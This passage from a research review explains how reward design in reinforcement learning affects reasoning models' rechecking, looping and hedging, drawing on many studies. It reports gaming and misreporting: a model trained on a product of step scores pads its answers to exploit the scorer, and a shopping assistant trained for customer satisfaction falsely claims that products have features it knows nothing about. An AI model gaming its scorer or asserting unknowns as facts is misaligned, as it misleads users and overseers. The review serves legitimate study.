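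A third option rewards each step for how much it changes the estimated chance of success. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.4, rises to 0.6, reaches 0.95 when the model finds the answer, and stays there during a recheck. The three steps earn 0.2, 0.35 and 0, for a total of 0.55. The total always equals the final estimate minus the first, however many steps the model takes.

This rule does reward corrections. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6, falls to 0.2 after a mistake and rises to 0.95 after the fix, the fix adds 0.75 to the reward. But the mistake already subtracted 0.4, so the total is again 0.55 and the model gains nothing by making mistakes in order to fix them. DASH, which credits each stretch of a trace by the answer it leads to, has a similar aim.

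The rule depends on a good estimate. If confident wording alone raises the estimate from 0.90 to 0.95, a recheck earns a reward of 0.05 for its wording, though the total bonus is limited because the estimate can't exceed 1. Idle rechecks that earn zero reward aren't discouraged either, so a model that already has the habit may keep it.

GRPO-R, which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, developed, uses the same cancellation with a different quantity. It changes the reward at each step to

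reward_t + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is a discount on later rewards, and Φ is based on the depth of a step's reasoning instead of the chance of success. The software measures depth by comparing next-token predictions from several of the model's later layers with the prediction from the last layer. A large difference suggests that the model is still reasoning in those layers, while a small one suggests that it is matching a familiar pattern. Φ is the negative of this depth score. Without discounting, the total reward from any step onwards is therefore the final reward plus that step's own depth score, and the scores of extra steps do not accumulate.

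GRPO-R sets the depth score to zero when it exceeds a threshold, because Sun and colleagues associate very high scores with overthinking. In flawed traces where the score suddenly jumped, they found that the step before the jump was often correct and the high-scoring step introduced an error. They call this "spurious verification" and attribute it to outcome rewards, but they did not test that explanation by comparing models trained with and without such rewards.

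The experiments used two small models trained on 2,000 mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 78.8% on MATH-500 with GRPO-R and 77.0% with GRPO. On the hardest subset of GPQA, it scored 41.4% with GRPO-R and 35.9% with GRPO, but GRPO was slightly ahead on the largest version of the test. These results suggest somewhat better reasoning with GRPO-R, but they measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the model rechecked less.

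### Higher accuracy with longer chains

Palandye and colleagues compared process and outcome rewards by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school word problems with GRPO and changing only the reward between runs. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the model used more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer. Three other runs mixed the two rewards.

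| Reward | Accuracy | Average deviation from the reference, in steps | Traces judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 3.0 | 56% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 6.5 | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 3.5 | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 3.6 | 40% |

Training with the process reward produced the most accurate model, but its chains were also the longest and least coherent. Some repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation, and GPT-4o often found contradictions in the chains. Palandye and colleagues warn that step-by-step feedback can produce overlong chains unless something also constrains the response as a whole. In their abstract, however, they credit process-only training with more valid traces and lengths closer to the reference, the opposite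 of what they measured.

Averaging the step scores should not reward padding when every step is right, but it can when some are wrong. With three right steps out of four, the score is 0.75. If the model repeats a right step and the software accepts the repeat, the score rises to 0.8. The length penalty for a four-step problem starts only above six steps, so it does not apply to this extra step. Giving the answer a tenth of the weight nearly halved the deviation in length and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

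Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. Chance could also explain why the mixture with only 10% process reward did worse than the outcome reward alone, though Palandye and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two signals. The ten-point gap between using only the process reward and using only the outcome reward is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from one tiny model and from problems that had reference steps to compare against. Palandye and colleagues judged validity and length on only 45 questions.

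### When the scorer rewards the wording

Step scores are most attractive on problems the model never solves, because GRPO learns nothing from them under an outcome reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved 45.6% of the problems in a standard mathematics set, and that 39.9% were still unsolved after one round of training.

Their method, VeriGate, uses the ordinary outcome reward whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses step scores only when every answer is wrong, and neither when every answer is right. For comparison, they also trained models on the product of the step scores alone, and on VeriGate's step scores without limiting them to groups where every answer is wrong. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

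| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the outcome reward | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate without the restriction | 21.7% | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% and 12%. In percentage points, the gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6, and most of the smaller model's gain comes from a single test. The restriction matters more than the exact formula, since adding it to the product reward raised that method's average from 10.0% to 26.7%.

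The product reward failed because the model learned to exploit the scorer. On a set of hard problems, its responses averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training but 0.03 on an independent one, while VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models got fewer than 2% of these problems right. The product-trained model's wrong responses with high step scores were generally longer than those with low step scores, and they overused certain stylistic words. Since every step that scores below 1 lowers the product, the scorer must have given many of the added steps nearly full marks.

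Scoring the content of a reasoning trace can change its wording more than the model's reasoning. Because of this risk, OpenAI has hidden the trace from the judge in some safety training.

VeriGate can also encourage padding. It gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, then compares these sums across the group. Suppose two wrong responses have steps that all score 0.5, and one has two steps while the other has four. The first step of the short response has a sum of 1.0 and an advantage of about −0.2, while the first step of the long response has a sum of 2.0 and an advantage of about +1.7. Training therefore favours openings that lead to longer attempts. The extra steps may help on a problem the model cannot yet solve, but some could contribute nothing. VeriGate provides no training signal on problems the model always solves, so it cannot remove needless checks there.

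### Penalising only the redundant part

A reward can discourage needless checks directly only if it depends on whether a step was useful as well as whether it was correct. *ATTNPO* (2026) includes instructions for an AI labeller on distinguishing necessary steps from redundant ones. Under these instructions, a check is necessary if it fixes an error, resolves a contradiction or settles real uncertainty. Checking reasoning that was already correct is usually redundant, as is deriving a right answer a second time. Like the measures of wasted tokens, these labels depend on hindsight.

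Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, find the first sentence of the trace that contains the model's final answer, which they call the "reasoning anchor", and treat everything after it as a tail. This avoids labelling each step. In four open reasoning models, the tail made up nearly 45% of the trace on average. A small DeepSeek model kept its first complete answer 95.8% of the time on MATH-500. Across six tests, it continued past the anchor for a similar share of the trace whether its final answer was right (39.8%) or wrong (42.5%).

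Their reward for a complete response is

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × (1 − β × tail length)

For the smaller of the two models, β is 0.0002, so a right answer with a tail of 1,400 tokens, about the average before training, scores 0.72. With the larger model's β of 0.0005, the same answer scores 0.30.

This penalty does not apply to most corrections. If a recheck replaces a wrong answer with a right one, the anchor moves to the new answer and the recheck is no longer part of the tail. Suppose the recheck in the earlier example, which fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 0.5% of right ones, takes 100 tokens. With β at 0.0002, the penalty is 0.02 if the right answer stands and zero if the recheck fixes an error. Rechecking then raises the expected reward only when the first answer has less than about a 92% chance of being right, compared with 98.4% under a plain outcome reward.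 However, a model that finds the right answer, abandons it and then returns to it is penalized for the whole detour.

GRPO would undermine the choice of β, because when every response in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation cancels β almost completely. Chang and colleagues instead mostly used DAPO, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This keeps β meaningful but also removes the problems the model always solves, where checking helps least.

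They compared their models with others trained to reason briefly, including L1-Max and DLER, a method that limits the length of the whole response. The table gives average accuracy and response length on five mathematics tests, with a cap of 8,192 tokens.

| Model size | Original | APR | L1-Max | DLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 44.7%, 5,195 tokens | 52.0%, 2,449 | 51.4%, 2,436 | 54.9%, 2,508 |
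| 7B | 55.2%, 4,931 tokens | 61.6%, 2,137 | 60.8%, 2,773 | 64.6%, 2,196 |

APR cut the length of responses by more than half while accuracy rose by about seven and six points. Much of the gain probably came from finishing within the token limit. The original 1.5B model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning in 351 of 480 attempts at the 2024 AIME, and APR raised its accuracy there from 19.2% to 29.0%. On MATH-500, the original model ran out in only 525 of 8,000 attempts, and accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.7% with APR.

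The penalty cut the text it targeted. Tails made up 14.2% of the trace in the smaller APR model, compared with 23.0% with DLER and 27.8% with L1-Max. Yet DLER was more accurate than APR at almost the same length, so the smallest tail doesn't guarantee the best reasoning. The models also had different training histories, so it is hard to attribute either result to the reward alone.

Yao, Huang and colleagues, in *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, work on exactly the easy problems that DAPO discards. Their method has the model edit its own traces:

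1. The model writes four responses to a problem.
2. If any of them is wrong, it writes four more in the usual way, and ordinary GRPO follows.
3. If all four are right, the model rewrites each trace and then gives a new answer based on the rewritten version.
4. If all eight answers are right, the four rewritten responses score 1 and the four originals score 0.

In the last case, the rewritten responses get an advantage of +1 and the originals get −1, even though every answer is correct. If a rewritten trace leads to a wrong answer, the whole group goes back to the ordinary outcome reward. The method doesn't require a separate step scorer and adds about 10% to the training time.

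The instructions are to make the trace better organised, more coherent and more accurate, with no mention of length. The typical rewritten trace was still about half as long as the original, though roughly a tenth were longer. After training, the models wrote shorter traces even without the editing stage. The table gives average accuracy and length on tests of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge.

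| Model | Original | GRPO | Self-rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9%, 4,355 tokens | 66.9%, 3,869 | 66.2%, 2,835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.1%, 4,025 tokens | 75.8%, 3,681 | 76.5%, 2,217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2%, 4,243 tokens | 78.2%, 3,887 | 78.8%, 2,293 |

An AI judge also rated the 8B model's traces 79.3 out of 100, up from 72.1. Since the editing improves presentation, that increase may partly reflect tidier prose. The stable accuracy is better evidence that the missing text was unnecessary.

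Restricting the edits to easy problems seems to help. When Yao and colleagues rewrote a random half of the samples instead, the 8B model's accuracy fell to 77.9% and its traces were longer, at 2,691 tokens. Rewriting every sample shortened the traces to 2,120 tokens, with an accuracy of 77.8%. With both self-rewriting and the length penalties they tested, longer training kept shortening the traces but lowered accuracy somewhat, so a developer has to decide when to stop.

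## Checking loops with other causes

DeepSeek trained several of the small DeepSeek models in the experiments above to reason only by imitating traces written by DeepSeek-R1, without rewarding them directly. These models still recheck right answers and sometimes repeat themselves until they run out of tokens, so their loops must have some cause other than direct rewards.

### Habits copied from a teacher

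In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to predict each next token in traces written by a stronger model, the teacher. Every token in those traces counts equally, so the student learns to write "Wait, let me check" as well as the step that solves the problem. If the teacher rechecks 70% of its answers, a student that imitates it perfectly will also recheck 70%, whether or not its own answers need it.

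Imitation may change a model more deeply than rewards do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes an analysis of attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text. In that analysis, imitation and distillation produced many new heads that contribute to reasoning, while GRPO, a reward-based training method, activated far fewer.

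A student model trained on a teacher's traces has no reward for a developer to correct. The developer could instead cut the rechecks out of those traces, but this could make the student's first answers less accurate. Kang and colleagues found that training on traces with more reflection made a model's first answer more accurate, as Hu and colleagues note. Later reinforcement learning can also reduce rechecking, as SAGE did in two distilled DeepSeek models.

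### Students that loop more than their teachers

Copying cannot explain why a student would loop more often than its teacher. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), presented at ICML in 2026, Pipis, Garg and colleagues found students that did so by a wide margin. They gave nine open reasoning models the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and counted a response as looping if it contained the same passage of roughly 30 words at least 20 times. The table gives results for seven of the models at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable next token.

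| Model | Training in reasoning | Responses that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Imitation of QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Imitation of QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Imitation of o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

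Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, which is why developers usually recommend higher temperatures, but the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the students had learned their teachers' behaviour imperfectly.

Researchers trained a small model from scratch on an artificial task to see how imperfect learning could cause a loop. Five paths lead out from a central node, and the model must walk from a start node, through the centre, to the end of a given path. In the example walks, the walker takes the right next step 70% of the time and jumps back to the start 30% of the time. Jumping back is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the centre is hard because the model has to work out where each path ends from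 a list of connections.

A model that cannot tell the five paths apart does best in training by splitting the 70% evenly, which gives each path 14%. Jumping back keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable single move. In general, if the easy move has probability p and the model confuses the right move with others, so that there are n candidates, each candidate gets

(1 − p) / n

When p is 0.3, three candidates are enough to make jumping back the most likely action. At temperature zero, such a model returns to the start every time it reaches the centre, whereas a perfect learner would go straight to the goal.

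The trained model behaved much like this. At temperature zero, it reached the goal in 5.5% of walks, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the paths were shorter and the choice was easier to learn, the model hardly looped and was nearly always right. Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion. In a reasoning trace, the easy move might be to restate a fact or recheck a sum, and the hard one to find the next step of a proof.

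The other mechanism can cause loops even without a hard choice. In a second version of the task, the example walks picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and started again if it was wrong. The model should have given each path a 20% chance, but it was off by a few percentage points and tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the centre. At temperature zero, it visited its most-used path an average of 11.8 times per walk and reached the goal in only 44% of walks. At higher temperatures, it succeeded about 99% of the time. A model trained on example walks that were slightly less likely to revisit a path reached the goal every time without repeating one.

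Both patterns have counterparts in real traces. On a problem about sorting 12 letters into pairs, the student model OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each pair goes in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the trace just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the student and its teacher. GPT-5 found a useful insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. On another problem, the student made a mistake, noticed the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

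Later in that second trace, the student found all three sets of digits it needed and then listed them endlessly. QwQ-32B also got stuck when it continued from that point at temperature zero, so a model trained with rewards can loop too, at least when the preceding text is already repetitive. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, because models grow more confident of repeating a passage the more often they have done so. Exact repetition may be a late symptom, because *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that models repeat the same ideas before they repeat the same words.

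An outcome reward with a length cap already discourages these loops, but training can penalise a loop only if it appears in a sampled response, and exact loops are rare at the higher temperatures that give varied samples. On the hardest problems, every response may fail, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Light reinforcement learning made almost no difference to Phi-4's looping. More of it might help, since QwQ-32B looped far less than the distilled Qwen model of the same size, though the two also differ in their training data. Pipis and colleagues suggest making the teacher's traces easier to learn from, such as by adding short hints at the points that are hard for student models.

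### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

A model may also keep checking because its careful answer differs from its first impression. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 counted three, but its immediate guess was two, and it then recounted several times. *The First Impression Problem* measures such guesses by making a model skip its reasoning and answer at once, 64 times per question. In tests of three reasoning models on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses differed most from the final answer than for the other half.

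Harder questions could produce both bad guesses and long traces. The models took about as long to reach a first answer in both groups, which counts against this explanation. The researchers also changed the guesses directly. For each of a set of letter-counting questions, they trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 50 differently worded statements of the answer. Some of the resulting models learned wrong answers to questions the original had guessed well, and others learned right answers to questions it had guessed badly. Control models learned statements about other questions.

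| Statements in training | Average length, tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to the test questions | 455 | 83.4% |
| Wrong answers to other questions (control) | 356 | 89.5% |
| Right answers to the test questions | 412 | 76.6% |
| Right answers to other questions (control) | 601 | 67.0% |

A false first impression lengthened responses by 28%, and a correct one shortened them by 31%. This is good evidence that the first impression affects how long the model reasons. But not all of the difference is needless checking. Accuracy changed too, so the models with correct first impressions may have made fewer mistakes that needed fixing.

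In another experiment, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer. This shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 54%. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose on the logic puzzles and AIME problems. The model normally attends much more to the question just before writing a word such as "Wait", and the researchers think that rereading the question revives the guess.

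Checking when a guess conflicts with the reasoned answer can be sensible if the guess is informative. DeepSeek-R1's guesses were right on 56% of the letter-counting questions in Chinese but only 3% of the 2024 AIME problems, where a disagreement is almost no evidence about the reasoned answer. An outcome reward that also penalized length could in principle teach a model to ignore such uninformative guesses. The available tests, which did not use reinforcement learning, are discouraging. Training the model to imitate its own short solutions halved the length of its letter-counting traces, but those with high conflict were still 27% longer than the rest, compared with 31.5% before. Training it to prefer short solutions over long ones widened the gap to 46%. Rewards for brevity may likewise shorten all traces without removing this cause of checking.

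The researchers also suggest that rewarding only the final answer may encourage repeated checking, but they did not test this. The model in their experiments had learned by imitation alone.

### What the model's activations contain

The arithmetic of outcome rewards suggested that a model rechecks too much partly because it cannot tell when it is likely to be right. Yet the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, contain some information about whether its answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They split reasoning traces into segments at words such as "wait" and "double-check" and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark each intermediate answer right or wrong. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the mark from the activations at the end of each segment.

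For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe ranked a right answer to a MATH problem above a wrong one 84% of the time. Stopping the model once the probe rated an answer at least 90% likely to be right cut token use by 19% and left accuracy at 88.6%. A threshold of 85% cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. The model often kept reasoning after its activations indicated that it could stop.

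This does not show that the model "knows" it is right, because the researchers trained the probe with the correct answers, and the model may be unable to use the same pattern when it decides whether to continue. The signal also depends on the subject. On logic puzzles, a probe trained on MATH ranked answers correctly only 63% of the time, and one trained on the puzzles themselves did little better, at 67%.

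Other probes detect whether a model has settled on an answer, right or wrong. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained probes to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B would finally choose. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often predict the option long before it was clear from the trace. Stopping early cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on the harder GPQA questions, with similar accuracy.

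Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces after every sentence and made the model answer at each cut. Its confidence in the final answer typically jumped at a single sentence, on average near the middle of the trace. Hedging and rechecking were common after that point but hardly affected the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in the text after the jump, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95% of the time. When they instead altered 20% of the numbers up to the jump and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer 61% of the time. The first test is easier to pass because the model can still read the original reasoning, but it does show that the later checks had little effect on the answer.

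The same research also suggests that not every recheck is an empty habit. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes recorded a large change in the expected answer. The changes did not consistently coincide with the backtracking, so the link holds for whole responses rather than individual checks.

Changing the reward is more likely to work here than with the other causes. Training with a length penalty would strengthen any link between the information the model already has and its decision to stop. The penalty would work best for large differences in confidence. The probe's estimates on MATH were off by about three percentage points on average, which is probably too coarse to distinguish a 95% chance of being right from 99%.

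### A reward for the wrong answer

Sometimes the reward itself is mistaken. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switched back and forth between two answers during training. In the card's example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It correctly derived S = 24 from −½S = −12 but kept writing 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," corrected itself several times, and finally gave 48 as its answer.

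The answer key for this problem was wrong, so training had given the model a higher reward for 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with such errors, and had seen it in Opus 4.5 too. Its researchers traced the answer to an internal feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. A separate tool that translates activations into words described 48 as the standard answer to a classic geometry problem. The model had apparently memorised the wrong answer but could still work out the right one.

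A wrong answer key can strongly affect training under GRPO, although the card does not say which algorithm Anthropic used. Suppose the correct answer is 24 but the key lists 48, and seven of eight responses answer 24 while one answers 48. The seven correct responses each get an advantage of −0.38, and the incorrect one gets +2.65. If that response derived 24 before writing 48, training reinforces both the sound derivation and the switch away from it.

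The memorised 48 then acts like the false first impressions in the letter-counting experiment, except that the model learned it through a reward. Having a memorised answer also distinguishes thrashing from Sonnet 5's recounting of graph edges, where the model had no settled answer to return to. Anthropic did not see such distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and does not expect it to be common outside training.

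Correcting the answer key would remove the cause, and further training with the right key should weaken the memorised answer, though the card reports no such test. Changing the form of the reward would not be enough, because with the wrong key still in place, a length penalty would just favour responses that reach 48 sooner.

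## How rewards for confidence and caution produce hedged answers

An answer can be right and still sound too doubtful. If a model replies "The capital of Australia is probably Canberra", a program that compares answers with a key gives it full marks with or without the word "probably". A person or an AI judge might mark the same reply down for vagueness or up for modesty. Rewards can therefore increase or decrease hedging, depending on who grades the answers and what the grader reads.

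### A right-or-wrong score ignores the wording

If a model has a 70% chance of being right, an outcome reward of 1 or 0 gives its answer 0.7 on average, whether the model calls the answer certain, 70% likely or a guess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reaches the same result from a formula that weighs a score for correctness against one for calibration. When correctness has all the weight, the reward does not depend on the stated confidence.

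Such a reward neither teaches nor corrects hedging, because the pushes towards hedged and plain wording cancel on average, as in the 70–30 example of rechecking. A model that learned to hedge from example responses can keep hedging throughout training, and one that always sounds sure can also stay that way.

A right-or-wrong reward discourages "I don't know", which scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns about 1/365 on average. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

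Benchmarks create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". A developer who uses these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the version that guesses.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

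t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The paper's text gives 2 for this threshold, which does not match its formula.) A model with a 70% chance of being right would now expect

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

from answering, so it does better to abstain. At 80% it would expect +0.2 and should answer.

Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers is not enough to make it abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and gave them the option to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that always answers and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0.

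The researchers then added the penalty to the training reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, varying only the penalty. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell below 2%.

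Higher penalties made the model too cautious, either temporarily or permanently. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on everything. That penalty makes answering worthwhile only above about 95% confidence, which a model early in training rarely has. Once every sampled response abstains, all the scores are 0 and the algorithm has no differences to learn from, even on puzzles the model could have learned to solve. The model trained with a penalty of 10 probably recovered because it still attempted a few of the easier puzzles.

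On competition mathematics, the tradeoff was more gradual for a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems, and its right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. Whether this is too much caution depends on how heavily errors are penalized in use. If 10 points are deducted per error, the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.35 points per problem, compared with 0.25 for the model trained with a penalty of 1. If only 1 point is deducted, they average 0.60 and 0.81, respectively.

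### Scoring the stated confidence

Abstaining is all or nothing, whereas a hedge can express any degree of doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model follow its answer with a number q, its estimated chance of being right. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

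c − (q − c)²

A model that states a confidence of 0.7 scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is 70%, its average score is 0.49, the highest average available. The table compares the three scoring methods for a model with this 70% chance. It counts "I don't know" under RLCR as a wrong answer with zero stated confidence.

| Response | Right-or-wrong score | With a penalty of 3 | RLCR |
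|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, stated as 100% certain | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Answer, stated as 70% certain | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| Answer, stated as 50% certain | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any true chance p, the expected RLCR reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence is accurate. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

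Both parts of the reward are necessary. If it scored only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Squaring the gap also matters, because under a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, the same strategy could score higher than an honest answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 points on average for correctness but lose 0.69 to the penalty, while the deliberately wrong answer would score zero.

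Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
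|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward seems to have stated near-100% confidence in almost every answer. A model that always states 100% has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, and this model's error of 0.37 matches its 37% of wrong answers. The two figures also match on the other tests. Its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, while the model trained with RLCR gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one 69% of the time.

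When the researchers trained on mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. Its confidence was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks (0.21 in the table), and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. That analysis could have produced the improvement, so Damani and colleagues tested both trained models with and without it. Adding the analysis to the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a model can give fairly well-calibrated confidence estimates without a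 long analysis of its uncertainty.

RLCR may still do little about the hedges that annoy users. Its reward applies to a number in a separate tag, so a model could put 0.99 in the tag and still write "it appears that" in the answer. Replacing every hedge with a number would not help much either, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, people don't talk that way. Their example is being "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

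The reward also does the least to discourage hedging where hedging is least necessary. A model that is 99% likely to be right loses only 0.0081 points on average by stating 90% confidence. GRPO can magnify this small difference in reward when every answer in a group is right and only the stated confidence differs, but Dr. GRPO would leave it small.

Later work has found other limits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this kind of training learns only from the confidence values the model samples. A model that always states 90% or 95% therefore gets no feedback showing that 60% would have scored better. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after RLCR, stated confidence clusters at a few values, and right and wrong answers share those values. It proposes CREDO, which takes a confidence value from the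 model without sampling it as text, so training can correct the value directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) still has the model state its confidence in words, but also uses what the model states during its reasoning.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method, which trains a model to abstain, with a model trained in the style of RLCR, which they had abstain whenever its stated confidence was too low. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty. When errors were penalized, the model trained to abstain did better, especially at high penalties. That fits the bunching problem, since at a penalty of 10 a model must distinguish 90% confidence from 92%.

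### Reward models that mark hedges down

With a preference reward, the judge's taste in wording becomes part of the score.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how an open reward model from the OpenAssistant chatbot project scores confident and hedged answers. They asked for the capitals of various countries and varied only the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with phrases that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and answers with phrases that weakened the claim, such as "I think it's", scored −1.86.

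Under the usual formula for preference rewards, a gap of 5.89 points means a judge would pick the plain response 99.7% of the time. The people whose choices trained the reward model had a much milder preference, choosing texts with weakening phrases only 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model seems to have exaggerated a slight human bias, but the comparison is rough because the test used bare opening phrases, while the people judged whole texts.

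Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. The base model and the version trained on example responses used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones. The version trained with a preference reward did the opposite.

This bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. When the right answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A correction reduced the bias, but the models still preferred a direct answer when they could already tell which answer was right. People also notice fewer factual errors in text that sounds assertive, according to research summarised in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

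A preference reward can therefore remove hedges that the evidence calls for. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that sometimes had no information about a feature the customer wanted. Before training for customer satisfaction, the model said that the feature was unknown in 62.3% of these cases and claimed that the product had it in 20.9%. After training, it said the feature was unknown in 9.7% and claimed the product had it in 84.5%. The probabilities it assigned to the possible answers suggested that it had become less likely to report the facts accurately, but not much more confused about them.

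The effect also depends on which text the grader scores. DeepSeek's helpfulness score for R1 covered only the final summary, so it could discourage hedges there without directly penalising doubt in the trace. A model trained this way could produce an anxious trace and then a confident answer, as Opus 5 sometimes did. Anthropic has not said that this kind of grading is the reason.

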